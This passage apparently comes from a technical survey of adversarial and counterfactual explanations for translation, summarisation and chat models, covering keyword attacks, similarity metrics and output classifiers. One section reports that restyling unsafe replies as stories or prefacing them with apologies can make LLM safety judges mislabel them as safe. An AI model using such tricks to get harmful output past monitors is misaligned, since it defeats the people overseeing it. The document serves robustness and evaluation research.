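A keyword attack succeeds when a chosen word appears anywhere in the output. Cheng and colleagues motivate it with the sentence "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order". Changing only "hilft" (helps) to "verhaftet" (arrests) in the German translation would turn the policeman's help into an arrest. For a single keyword $k$, the loss is

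$$L = \min_{t} \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\right\}$$

The difference now measures how far the keyword's score falls below the highest score of any other word, and the minimum selects the position where the keyword is closest to scoring highest. With several keywords, the attack sums one such term per keyword. It also blocks any position where a keyword already scores highest, because two keywords might otherwise compete for the same position.

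Cheng and colleagues call the keyword attack harder than the non-overlapping attack, yet it succeeded more often when it targeted a single keyword. The keyword attack can leave the rest of the output unchanged, as when "yeltsin stays home after illness" became "yeltsin stays home after police arrest".

A keyword divides outputs into texts that contain it and texts that don't, so a change from one group to the other is well defined. That doesn't show that the new output is wrong. To make "police arrest" appear in a summary, Seq2Sick changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter of chronic food shortages" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter of chronic food shortages". The summary became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". This is nonsense, but so is the new input. Because the input now mentions detectives and an apprehension, the correct summary has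 probably changed, if there still is one.

The other two published "police arrest" examples are harder to excuse, because the summaries include arrests that the altered sentences do not mention. In one, the attack changed "congolese rebels" to "nordic detectives" and replaced the name of the town they had entered with an unknown-word marker. In the resulting summary, Nordic police had arrested a number of people in Congo. In the Yeltsin sentence, "cops cops" replaced "nursing a" before "respiratory infection", and the summary gave an arrest as the reason he stayed at home. Cheng and colleagues found that the inserted words and the keywords occur together in the training data. These pairs therefore have some explanatory value, because they show that words about police can lead the model to add an arrest to the summary even when the text reports none.

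Cheng and colleagues checked whether their edits had preserved meaning by running 500 sentences through an online sentiment classifier, and found that only 2.2% changed class. This is a weak test because a news sentence can acquire a different subject, verb or number without becoming more positive or negative. Replacing "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", for example, would hardly affect its sentiment. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. On one set of news sentences, it rose from 102 to 114 for the non-overlapping attack but to 352 for attacks with two keywords, which suggests that the two-keyword attacks left many sentences badly garbled.

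Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, observe that an attack's goal is "harder to define" in translation than in classification. They also used a keyword attack, but changed at most three words and chose replacements that kept the whole sentence's embedding as similar as possible. The attack succeeded on 27.5% of sentences for a recurrent translator and 10.5% for a transformer. Cheng and colleagues had reached 100% with one keyword on a recurrent translator trained on a similar dataset of the same size. The two groups used different test sentences and search methods, so the embedding constraint may account for only part of the gap.

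Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than image classifiers, partly because they have so many possible outputs. In their results, however, this robustness depends on how a successful attack is defined. Every attack on their summariser would succeed if any change to the output counted, but more than half failed when three keywords had to appear in the summary.

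### Meaning kept in the source and lost in the output

Hsieh and colleagues also tried an attack whose edits are less likely to change the correct translation. They replaced one word in each sentence with a common misspelling and measured BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. The recurrent model's score fell from 25.10 to 13.44, and the transformer's fell from 34.90 to 26.02. Readers can usually tell which word a common misspelling stands for, so the lower scores are probably due to errors by the models.

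*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into the general criterion that an adversarial example should keep the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. This is the closest of the four criteria to what an adversarial explanation requires. If two sentences mean the same thing, a good translator should produce translations that mean the same thing, so a pair whose translations differ in meaning exposes a fault.

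They measure the two halves separately. The source similarity $s_{\text{src}}(x, \hat{x})$ compares the original sentence $x$ with the altered one $\hat{x}$. On the output side, they take a reference $y$, which is a human translation of the original sentence, and measure how similar it is to the model's translation before the edit, $y_M$, and after it, $\hat{y}_M$. The relative decrease is

$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M) - s_{\text{tgt}}(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M)}$$

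or zero if the edit made the translation no less similar to the reference. A fall in similarity from 0.60 to 0.45 is a relative decrease of 0.25. Dividing by the original similarity allows comparison between languages that are easy and hard to translate. When one number is needed, Michel and colleagues add the two scores and call the attack a success if

$$s_{\text{src}}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1$$

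This is the same as requiring $d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$, so the output must have lost more than the source did.

"On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models" compares three kinds of edit, each of which uses a gradient method like HotFlip's to replace three words. An unconstrained edit could use any word, and it changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?) to "construisant faire cela ?" (building do this?). A nearest-neighbour edit could use only the ten words with the closest embeddings, and it changed "pourquoi" to "interrogez" (interrogate). A character swap exchanged neighbouring letters inside a word, as in "Puorquoi", and had to produce a string outside the model's vocabulary.

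These are the averages for a recurrent French-to-English translator that works with whole words:

| Edit to the French | Source similarity | Relative decrease in the English | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Character swaps | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |

Unconstrained edits did the most damage to the translations and would rank first if only the output counted. But an unchanged sentence has a source similarity of 1 and a decrease of 0, which sum to 1, and unconstrained edits scored no better than that on average. Only character swaps stayed above 1 on average across all the language pairs and models that Michel and colleagues tried.

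A training experiment by Michel and colleagues supports the suspicion that unconstrained edits often change the correct translation. They trained the same kind of translator on altered French sentences paired with the original English references, then tested it on ordinary French. Training on unconstrained edits lowered its quality score from 55.67 to 53.39, while training on character swaps left it almost unchanged at 55.60. They attribute the drop to references that were no longer acceptable translations of the altered sentences.

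The successful edits explain rather little about this translator. It has a fixed vocabulary of 40,000 words and processes every misspelling outside that vocabulary identically. A character swap therefore mostly shows that the model can't recognise the misspelt word, a limitation its designers already knew about.

The sum can exceed 1 even when the edit has turned the source into a different sentence, as may happen with a source similarity of 0.50 and a decrease of 0.60. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, and anyone choosing a pair as an explanation should also set a minimum for the source similarity. They suggest extending the criterion to classification by setting the output score to 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. Any change from the right label to a wrong one would then decrease the score by 1, and the sum would exceed 1 however little the two inputs had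 in common. This is presumably why they say the threshold would need adapting.

### How far to trust the similarity scores

The figures above all use chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters two texts share. Michel and colleagues chose it after a study in which French speakers rated 900 pairs of original and altered sentences, and English speakers rated 1,200 pairs of references and translations. The scale ran from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning in well-formed language). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed.

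The correlation between chrF and the human ratings was 0.586 for French and 0.497 for English, compared with 0.415 and 0.357 for BLEU. METEOR, which matches synonyms and different forms of a word, reached 0.440 and 0.478. chrF's advantage over METEOR was statistically significant only in French. One reason chrF correlated better than BLEU is that it counts the unchanged letters in a misspelt word as matches, whereas BLEU treats the whole word as wrong.

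These correlations make chrF the best of the three scores, but it is far from a substitute for a human reader. It is least reliable for character swaps, the only kind of edit that consistently passes the test. Among the French pairs, its correlation with the ratings was 0.383 for character swaps and about 0.6 for the other two kinds of edit.

Both halves of the criterion can go wrong, as in an example Michel and colleagues give of an unsuccessful attack. The French sentence "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader would understand at once, but the source similarity was only 0.545. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", which loses the month, but the relative decrease was zero, probably because the human reference began with "This is". The sum is 0.545, so the attack counts as unsuccessful, although an understandable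 source with a translation that has lost a fact looks like just what the criterion should find.

The criterion can just as easily count a harmless paraphrase as a successful attack. If a trivial edit has a source similarity of 0.95 and leads the translator to a different but equally good wording, the similarity to a single reference might drop from 0.60 to 0.50. The sum is then about 1.12, which counts as a success. Dreyer and Marcu found that one sentence can have millions or billions of acceptable translations, so a lower similarity to one reference is weak evidence that a translation is damaged.

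A similarity model trained on large amounts of text should recognise more paraphrases than chrF, but such a model has adversarial examples of its own. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, describes a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Changing "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down" rightly changed the classifier's answer. But a popular sentence encoder rated the two versions similar enough to count as equivalent, so a standard attack would have counted the encoder's mistake as the classifier's.

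Morris then attacked two similarity models: the Universal Sentence Encoder, which represents each text as a single vector, and BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. The attack replaced at least three words in a text with their antonyms and checked whether the similarity stayed high. Morris scored each model on how many genuine adversarial examples it accepted relative to these false ones, where 0 meant the check was useless. Across nine combinations of classifier and dataset, the encoder scored from 0.383 to 0.730 and BERTScore from 0.290 to 0.590. The encoder scored higher every time, though once by only 0.001. BERTScore matches human judgments better when comparing translations, so the model that works best on ordinary translations may work poorly on texts that someone has altered on purpose.

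Michel and colleagues' criterion scores the similarity of the outputs as well as the inputs, so an attack may appear to succeed because the translation model made a mistake or because either similarity score is wrong.

Whether an attack counts as successful can also depend on the choice of score. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, compared how much attacks changed the translations with how much they changed the sources. Their crudest attack scrambled letters, turning "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" into "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa". Under attacks of this kind, chrF similarity to the original fell by 0.25 more for the translations than for the sources. With BERTScore the difference was -0.01, so the translations had changed no more than the sources.

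Burnyshev and colleagues call translation models robust because, for most of their attacks, the output changed about as much as the input. One edit replaced "gallon" with the invented word "ormoneon", and the Russian translation mentioned a hormone. That is a sensible guess at a strange word, so the changed output reflects the edit more than any weakness in the translator.

Attacks on translation compare the new translation with the original one, so they need no human reference. This works because a model that translates well should keep the same meaning when the source does. In story generation, there is usually no reference, and the first story can't be used to judge the second because both can be acceptable however much they differ.

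### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks mostly keep the idea of lost quality, but differ in how they measure it. Wang and colleagues describe translation as classification with an infinite number of outputs. Their method for classifiers first groups texts and their predicted labels into three clusters with similar meanings, and trains a substitute model to predict the cluster. It then replaces words with synonyms until the substitute's prediction changes or the text becomes too different from the original. The clusters amount to an output partition found by a program, but they only guide the search. For translation, Wang and colleagues measure success by the relative decrease in BLEU and chrF, and report beating earlier attacks by up to 0.64 and 0.62 respectively. These scores show that the new translations are further from the reference, but not how they differ from it.

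For summarisation, *AdvSumm* (2025) notes that changing a person's name in the source can make a summary biased and unfaithful. This kind of edit suits an adversarial explanation because usually only the name should change in the summary, so any other difference is suspect. However, the paper's proposed training method makes small changes to the numbers that one half of the model passes to the other. These changes may make a summariser more robust, but they don't correspond to words that a reader could compare.

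*Exposing the Cracks* (2025) studies large language models that receive retrieved information along with the sentence they translate. The attack alters the meanings given in that information, in some cases to their opposites. This removes one difficulty, because the source sentence and therefore its correct translation stay the same, but the alterations were still hard to check. The average similarity to the true meaning was 0.87 both for Finnish alterations meant to stay close to it and for Korean alterations meant to depart from it, so no single threshold would separate the two kinds. When a language model had to write the opposite of a given meaning, automatic judges found a contradiction in 63% of cases for Finnish and 87% for Korean.

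In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to rewrite English sentences so that two dedicated translation models, NLLB and Helsinki, would translate them badly. The attacker wrote several versions of each sentence, and training made the versions with higher rewards more likely. The main reward was the fall in a quality score from COMET, a model that compares a translation with its source and needs no human reference. Smaller rewards favoured correct grammar and a similar length and meaning to the original sentence.

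This criterion measures how well the new translation matches the meaning of the new source. It allows the correct translation to change, which is useful because almost any edit to the source changes it slightly. On English texts from a 2025 translation benchmark, the rewrites lowered the average COMET score from 0.63 to 0.48. When the same language model was only instructed to make the text harder to translate, without the training, the score was 0.64. Ten native German speakers also rated translations into German, a language that Zogaj and colleagues had not used in training. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating fell from 56.51 for the original sentences to 41.29 for the rewrites. The ratings for the naturalness and grammar of the English fell much less, by 7.1 and 2.6 points, so clumsy English is unlikely to be the whole cause.

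This is good evidence that the rewrites are harder to translate, but they make poor explanations. Every rewrite above a fairly low similarity threshold earned the same reward for meaning, and the raters didn't judge whether the meaning was preserved. One original sentence described Meghan's rebranding as an "attempt to flog poshness to the little people". The rewrite called it a "swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which is close to the reverse. Nearly every word also changed, so a reader can't tell which change made the sentence harder to translate.

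Patterns across many rewrites may be more informative than any single pair. When training went on too long, the rewriting model began to repeat itself, and "high high" appeared 1,965 times. Zogaj and colleagues suggest that such overused phrases could show what translators handle especially badly. They also warn that the rewriting model may exploit flaws in COMET, the quality score, in which case a repeated phrase would reveal a weakness in the score instead.

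## Turning a text generator into a classifier by labelling its output

Madsen and colleagues suggest attaching an offensive-text classifier to the output of a sequence-to-sequence model. Together, the two take in a text and return a class, as a sentiment classifier does.

Write $M$ for the model that writes the text and $C$ for the output classifier that labels it. The composed system is then

$$F(x) = C(M(x))$$

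and an edit from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ flips its label if $F(x) \neq F(\tilde{x})$. This is a flip relative to an output partition, except that a program now decides which class each text belongs to. Goethals and colleagues treat the generator and classifier as one system in the same way to produce what they call prompt-counterfactual explanations. The examples below assume greedy decoding, so that each prompt has one reply.

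### What the output classifier restores

$C$ assigns each text exactly one label from a short list, so we can compare two replies by their labels even if they have no words in common. When there are only two labels, each is the foil for the other, so "Why was this reply offensive?" means "Why was this reply offensive rather than inoffensive?"

SEA, the paraphrase method, needs only a classifier's predictions, so it carries over almost unchanged. It paraphrases the prompt, has $M$ reply to each paraphrase, labels the replies with $C$, and keeps the closest paraphrase whose reply gets a different label. The search takes more computation than it does for a film-review classifier, because $M$ must generate a full reply for every candidate.

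HotFlip doesn't transfer so directly. It needs a gradient from the loss back to the input words, but here the loss depends on the input through a reply made of discrete tokens. A very small change to the input nearly always leaves every token of the reply unchanged, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero.

The score from $C$ also describes only the finished reply, so it doesn't show how close $M$ came to producing a different one, whereas a sentiment classifier's probabilities show how close it came to choosing the other label. $M$ might have assigned an insulting reply almost the same probability as the polite one it produced, and $C$ could still score the polite one at 0.02.

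### The missing right answer

Developers train classifiers such as $C$ on annotators' judgments of whether a reply is offensive. An adversarial explanation requires knowing whether the reply to a particular prompt ought to be offensive. Toxicity datasets label texts but don't record this. Without that information, flipping the composed system's label gives only a counterfactual explanation.

The prompts and replies in this table are invented.

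| Prompt | Reply | Label from $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Write a toast for my brother's birthday | To Tom, the kindest man I know | inoffensive |
| Write an insulting toast for my brother's birthday | To Tom, still the family idiot at forty | offensive |
| Compose a toast for my brother's birthday | To Tom, still the family idiot at forty | offensive |

Adding "insulting" flips the label, and the pair of prompts shows which word turned the toast nasty. The model did what the user asked, so this is a counterfactual explanation of a model that works. Changing "write" to "compose" instead produces the same nasty toast and the same label, but most people would call that a mistake. $C$ can't distinguish the two cases, because whether the toast is a mistake depends entirely on what the user wanted.

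To count the "compose" pair as adversarial, someone has to add a norm, such as that an inoffensive paraphrase of a prompt must not turn an inoffensive reply offensive. In general, if $g(x)$ is the label that the reply to $x$ ought to have, the pair is adversarial when

$$F(x) = g(x) = g(\tilde{x}) \quad \text{and} \quad F(\tilde{x}) \neq g(\tilde{x})$$

The paraphrase norm specifies just enough of $g$ for this. Under the norm, the two prompts should get the same label if the first reply was acceptable. The norm does not cover the prompt that asked for an insult.

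A stricter norm would forbid all offensive replies. Then $g$ would be "inoffensive" for every prompt, and the insulting toast would also be a mistake. The right answer would stay the same even if the two prompts differed in meaning, so a small edit would matter only because it makes the explanation easier to read.

That norm would be wrong for a translator, since a faithful translation of an insult should also be insulting. A better norm is that the translation should be offensive exactly when the source is. This gives every source sentence a right answer, provided that somebody can label offensive text in both languages. Which flips count as adversarial pairs therefore depends on the norm, and the choice of norm depends on what the model is for.

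### Flips that come from the classifier

If an edit flips the composed system's label, it has changed the reply in a way that affects how $C$ labels it. The change may still be small, and the new reply may be no worse than the original.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example from toxic-bert, a public toxicity classifier. The classifier scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.6806 and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" at 0.8995. If the threshold for "toxic" is 0.70, only the sentence about the Muslim man gets that label.

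Suppose a translator produced these two sentences, both faithfully, from French sources that differed in the same single word. The composed system's label would flip because of toxic-bert's scores and the choice of threshold, since the system would label both sentences toxic at a threshold of 0.60 and neither at 0.95. Yet the explanation would seem to show that the translator writes toxic text when the source mentions a Muslim. If annotators judged both French sentences inoffensive, the pair would even count as adversarial under the norm for translators, although the translator made no mistake.

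Style can have a similar effect. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies as bullet points, news or a story while keeping their meaning, then tested them on safety judges, which are models that label replies as safe or unsafe. The restyling had virtually no effect on human judgments, but the story versions made some safety judges more likely to label an unsafe reply as safe. Bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. An edit that leads a model to apologise before giving the same harmful answer could therefore flip the label.

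If $C$ also reads the prompt, the label can change even when the reply doesn't. For example, "Yes, that's true" is a fine reply to a question about the capital of France but a bad one to a racist claim. Goethals and colleagues classify only the output, so their system would give both replies the same label. A classifier that reads the prompt can distinguish them, but offensive words in the prompt may also affect its label, even when the reply rightly rejects them.

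### Large changes that leave the label alone

The reply can also change a great deal without its label flipping. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, gives nearly identical scores to very different toxic texts near the top of its scale. One completion by the model Mistral-Nemo, in which a character laughs, swears, and says that viewers are watching a murder, scored 0.9956. A reply full of swearing but with no violence could plausibly score about the same. If an edit to the prompt changed the reply from swearing to a murder, a search for label flips would miss it, though the user may want exactly that change explained.

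Here the classifier's scale is too coarse. In other cases the classifier labels outputs correctly but partitions them by the wrong property. If a reworded question makes a chat model recommend ten times the correct dose of a medicine, the replies to both versions are inoffensive, and $C$ should label them both that way. A better toxicity classifier wouldn't help, because the user needs one that checks doses.

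### How often output classifiers are wrong

Goethals and colleagues assume that a good enough classifier exists, and note that whether one does depends on the characteristic. For toxicity, the evidence is mixed at best. The best toxicity classifier in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) was right 79% of the time. Across the models tested, accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which social group the text was about.

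An explanation needs two labels, which makes matters worse. If $C$ is right 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get exactly one of the two labels wrong for

$$2 \times 0.79 \times 0.21 \approx 33\%$$

of pairs. Each such error either creates a false flip or hides a real one. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that misjudges one reply will often misjudge a similar reply in the same direction. Accuracy was also 20% greater on the part of the test data that GPT-3 had written than on the human part. That is mildly reassuring, since $C$ reads only machine-written text, but current models write rather differently from GPT-3.

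Some of the errors follow a pattern, and an edit to the prompt can easily trigger them. Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in standard American English, and the average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15. He assumed that all the tweets were harmless and used another model to identify the dialect, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the tweets' content. But older studies found a gap in the same direction. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in 2019, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African-American English.

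One of Ghimire's example pairs is "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". If a chat model answers in the dialect of the prompt, rewording the prompt in African-American English could push the reply's toxicity score over the threshold without making the reply any ruder. The pair would then look like a standard adversarial explanation, because the two prompts mean the same thing and the reply appears to have turned toxic.

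A further problem with large language models, which are now common as judges, is that their verdicts on the same text can vary. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks that included toxicity and safety. The researchers repeated the question, added a random string to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. None of this gives a judge new information, yet the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on average. The researchers picked items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rate for ordinary replies should be lower.

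The most worrying result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to adversarial attacks and found the judges on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The study labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so this isn't an everyday error rate. But a search for label flips selects its replies in much the same way, by trying many prompts and keeping those whose replies $C$ flags. The study also found that a disproportionate share of the apparent success of an attack that samples many replies came from judges' false alarms.

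A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that $M$ never writes anything offensive and that $C$ wrongly flags 2% of its replies. If the errors are independent, a search through 100 paraphrases will find at least one flip with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

and every flip it finds will be false. A low error rate on ordinary text is therefore not enough to make the pairs from a long search trustworthy.

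### Separating the classifier's errors from the model's behaviour

The easiest check is how far the two scores lie from the threshold. A move from 0.69 to 0.71 may be noise, and the flip would vanish if the threshold were slightly different. A large gap rules out a near-tie but not bias. In the example of the man with the gun, any threshold from 0.69 to 0.89 would produce the same flip.

A second classifier can catch errors peculiar to the first, but it helps less when both make the same mistakes, which seems to be common. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) tests three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, on replies for which experts had settled the right label. All three models missed the same 14.2% of toxic replies and flagged the same 4.3% of non-toxic ones. If their errors were independent, the models would have to miss about 52% of toxic replies and flag about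 35% of non-toxic ones, since $0.52^3 \approx 0.14$ and $0.35^3 \approx 0.043$. Models that poor would be close to useless as judges, so their errors more likely overlap. Training the second classifier on different data may not help either, since Davidson and colleagues found the same bias with all five of their datasets.

Disagreement between classifiers is still a useful warning that a verdict may be unstable. The Meta researchers found that the strength of the majority in a panel of models was the best single-shot signal of which verdicts would be unstable. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that a carefully chosen panel of judges is more reliable, although it still reacts to surface features of the text. It also warns that judges that agree more with people aren't necessarily less sensitive to such features, so a high published agreement rate doesn't establish whether a particular flip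 is real.

Human labels are the most direct check, and they are practical for explanations because $C$ can do the searching and people need to read only the few pairs it returns. They should read the replies without knowing how $C$ labelled them. Human labelling removes many false flips, but it can't recover the real flips that $C$ missed, because nobody sees those pairs.

People don't agree perfectly about offensiveness either. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises two studies by Sap and colleagues. In one, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. In the other, annotators with more racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black language and harsher on African-American English. Whoever commissions the labels therefore has to decide who the annotators should be and what they should know about each reply.

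One can also test $C$ without running $M$, by making the suspicious change to the first reply by hand and labelling the result. If changing only "Christian" to "Muslim" flips the label, the explanation is mostly about $C$. If the label stays the same under every such harmless change, and people agree with its labels for both replies, the original flip is good evidence about $M$.

### Asking the model for a label instead

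Another way to get classes from a language model is to have it output only a label. This needs no output classifier. On tasks such as sentiment, it also means there is again a correct answer to compare the model's label with, because annotators have labelled the inputs.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, published in September 2026, takes this approach. The model classifies a text, edits it to flip the label, and then classifies the edited version. The explanation passes if the label flips. In the sample exchange for film reviews, the model labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" negative, rewrites it as "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and labels the new version positive.

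The researchers ran ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one statement followed from another. Sampling was off, so each model always gave the same text the same label. The table shows the share of edits that flipped the label for six of the models, using the plainest prompt.

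| Model | Film reviews | Whether a statement follows |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaMA, 70 billion | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. The smallest model's edits to film reviews averaged about half the length of the text but almost never changed the label it assigned, so it didn't fail by being too cautious.

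The researchers also compared the edits with words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the right label. Averaged over prompts, 50% to 59% of the largest models' edits fell on those words, compared with 26% to 34% for the smallest models.

Another prompt, which kept the classification and the edit in one conversation, gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. A third had the model list the words behind its label and then change only those. This produced edits closer to the original text and to the human evidence. The researchers say that it also lowered the flip rate, but its flip rate was higher than the plainest prompt's in 11 of the 20 combinations, and the drop is consistent only for the Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more.

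A high flip rate is only weak evidence that the model has identified which words produced its original label. In the sample exchange, the rewritten review is so plainly positive that any competent classifier would label it positive, so the flip mainly shows that the model can write a favourable review. The explanations are also counterfactual by design, because the edit is meant to change the correct answer along with the prediction.

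Even an explanation with a perfect score would show only how the model labels text. The researchers acknowledge that using only two labels limits what their results show about open-ended generation. Suppose a cinema uses the same model to answer its reviewers. Changing "dull" to "enjoyable" in a review may flip its sentiment label, but the cinema wants to know why one of the answers was rude. A spelling mistake or the reviewer's name could have made the answer rude without changing the label.

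One could ask the model whether its answer to a given review would be rude. This labels the right property, but the label is a prediction, and the model may be wrong about what it would write. Checking the prediction means generating the answer and deciding whether it is rude, which again requires an output classifier.

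## Label flips when one prompt gives different outputs

The composed system gives each prompt a single label only under greedy decoding. When a chat model samples its tokens, as most do, the same prompt can produce an offensive birthday toast on one run and a kind one on the next. Suppose that 30% of a model's toasts are offensive, and that changing "write" to "compose" in the prompt makes no difference to that share. If someone samples one toast for each version, the two labels will differ with probability

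$$2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$$

Two runs of the unedited prompt would differ just as often, so a flip does not show that the edit caused it. For this reason, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) call the comparison of two single outputs "fundamentally flawed" in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*.

Going back to greedy decoding is a poor solution, because a toast that appears in 30% of sampled runs may never be the greedy output. Explaining the greedy output could therefore miss the behaviour that users complain about.

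### From single outputs to rates

The usual solution is to sample many outputs and compare how often they show some property. This share is the prompt's behaviour rate. With outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ sampled for a prompt $x$, the estimated rate of label $a$ is

$$\hat{b}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[C(y_i) = a]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the classifier $C$ assigns the label and 0 if it doesn't. If $C$ returns a score, one can take the mean score instead. An edit then "flips" the prompt when it moves the rate or the mean across a threshold.

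The threshold strongly affects which edits count as flips. At 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip and a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 isn't, although the second edit had a far larger effect. Goethals and colleagues leave the choice to the user, because it depends on what the user wants to avoid. If a prompt leads to toxic text in 3% or 4% of runs, its average toxicity hardly matters, and the user needs to know which words to remove so that toxic text almost never appears.

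They illustrate the approach with GPT-2, an early language model, and the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". They sampled 100 stories and scored the sentiment of each. Many were very negative, but some were positive, so it would be wrong to say that removing "horrible" turns a negative story into a positive one. They then sampled 100 stories without the word, and the average score rose from below zero to above zero. The explanation is therefore that without "horrible", the average sentiment would be positive. Even without the word, GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories. A user who wanted very negative stories to be rare would get a different explanation for the same prompt, or none.

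### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals and colleagues list non-determinism as one of four challenges in applying counterfactual explanations to text generators, and they address each one. A generated document isn't a class, so they attach a classifier to the output. Most older methods lose sentence structure by treating the input as an unordered set of features. Goethals and colleagues instead keep the prompt in order and let the user choose whether to test words, sentences or whole documents. They mainly replace a removed unit with underscores, rather than deleting it or using a synonym, to mark that something is there but hidden. To handle non-determinism, they score many outputs for each version of the prompt instead of one.

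Their algorithm works as follows when the units are words:

1. Sample a number of outputs for the unedited prompt and compute the score. If it isn't above the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
2. Mask each word in turn, sample the same number of new outputs and compute the score again.
3. Starting with the lowest score, keep every word whose masking brought the score below the threshold. Each is an explanation by itself.
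4. Combine the remaining words into sets and test those, with smaller sets first. When a set works, discard all larger sets that contain it.
5. Stop after finding five explanations, running out of sets or reaching the time limit of 60 seconds.

Step 4 ensures that no explanation contains a word it could do without, at least according to the samples.

With 10 samples per version, masking a 12-word prompt one word at a time takes 130 outputs, 10 for the original and 120 for the masked versions. A sentiment classifier would need 13 runs. If masking one word never flips the label, testing the 66 pairs takes up to 660 more outputs, and testing the 220 sets of three takes up to 2,200 more. With 100 samples per version, the single-word step alone takes 1,300 outputs.

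Goethals and colleagues ran the algorithm on LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) in three case studies.

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Story sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | news headlines | openings of sentences | long story prompts |
| Classifier | PoliticalBiasBERT (left, centre or right) | a RoBERTa-based model (toxic or not) | sentiment scorer from the NLTK software library |
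| Score | share of right-leaning articles | share of toxic outputs | mean negativity |
| Outputs per version | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Threshold | 5/10 | 5/100 | 0 |
| Units masked | words | words | sentences |
| Explanations per prompt, LLaMA | 3.06 | 5.00 | 2.47 |
| Explanations per prompt, OLMo | 4.77 | 4.43 | 2.40 |

In the political study, the models wrote articles for the headlines. The researchers chose headlines that usually led to right-leaning articles, and say they could equally have chosen left-leaning ones. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", 8 of 10 articles from each model leaned right. For LLaMA, masking "RFK" lowered the count to 3, and so did masking "after" and "accusation" together. For OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" lowered it to 0, and masking "challenges" or "to" lowered it to 1.

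Some of these words make sense as explanations, but "to" doesn't. If the explanations are real, Goethals and colleagues are right that unintuitive ones may be more valuable, because nobody could have guessed them from reading the prompt.

For other headlines, the algorithm found no set of words that flipped the label when masked. Masking never brought LLaMA's 10 out of 10 for "Netanyahu government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel" below the threshold. A model that leans one way regardless of the prompt would give this result, and the researchers consider that informative in itself. But the search may also have run out of time before it found the right set of words.

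### Testing the explanations on new prompts

A good explanation should help predict the results of other prompts. Goethals and colleagues identified the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to how often they appeared in headlines. "IMF", "Netanyahu" and "Trump" were among them for both models. They then searched 21,382 unused headlines for the 100 with the most of these words, and had OLMo write articles for them.

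| Headlines given to OLMo | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 38.3% |
| 100 rich in the identified words | 49.8% |
| The same 100, with synonyms for those words | 31.4% |

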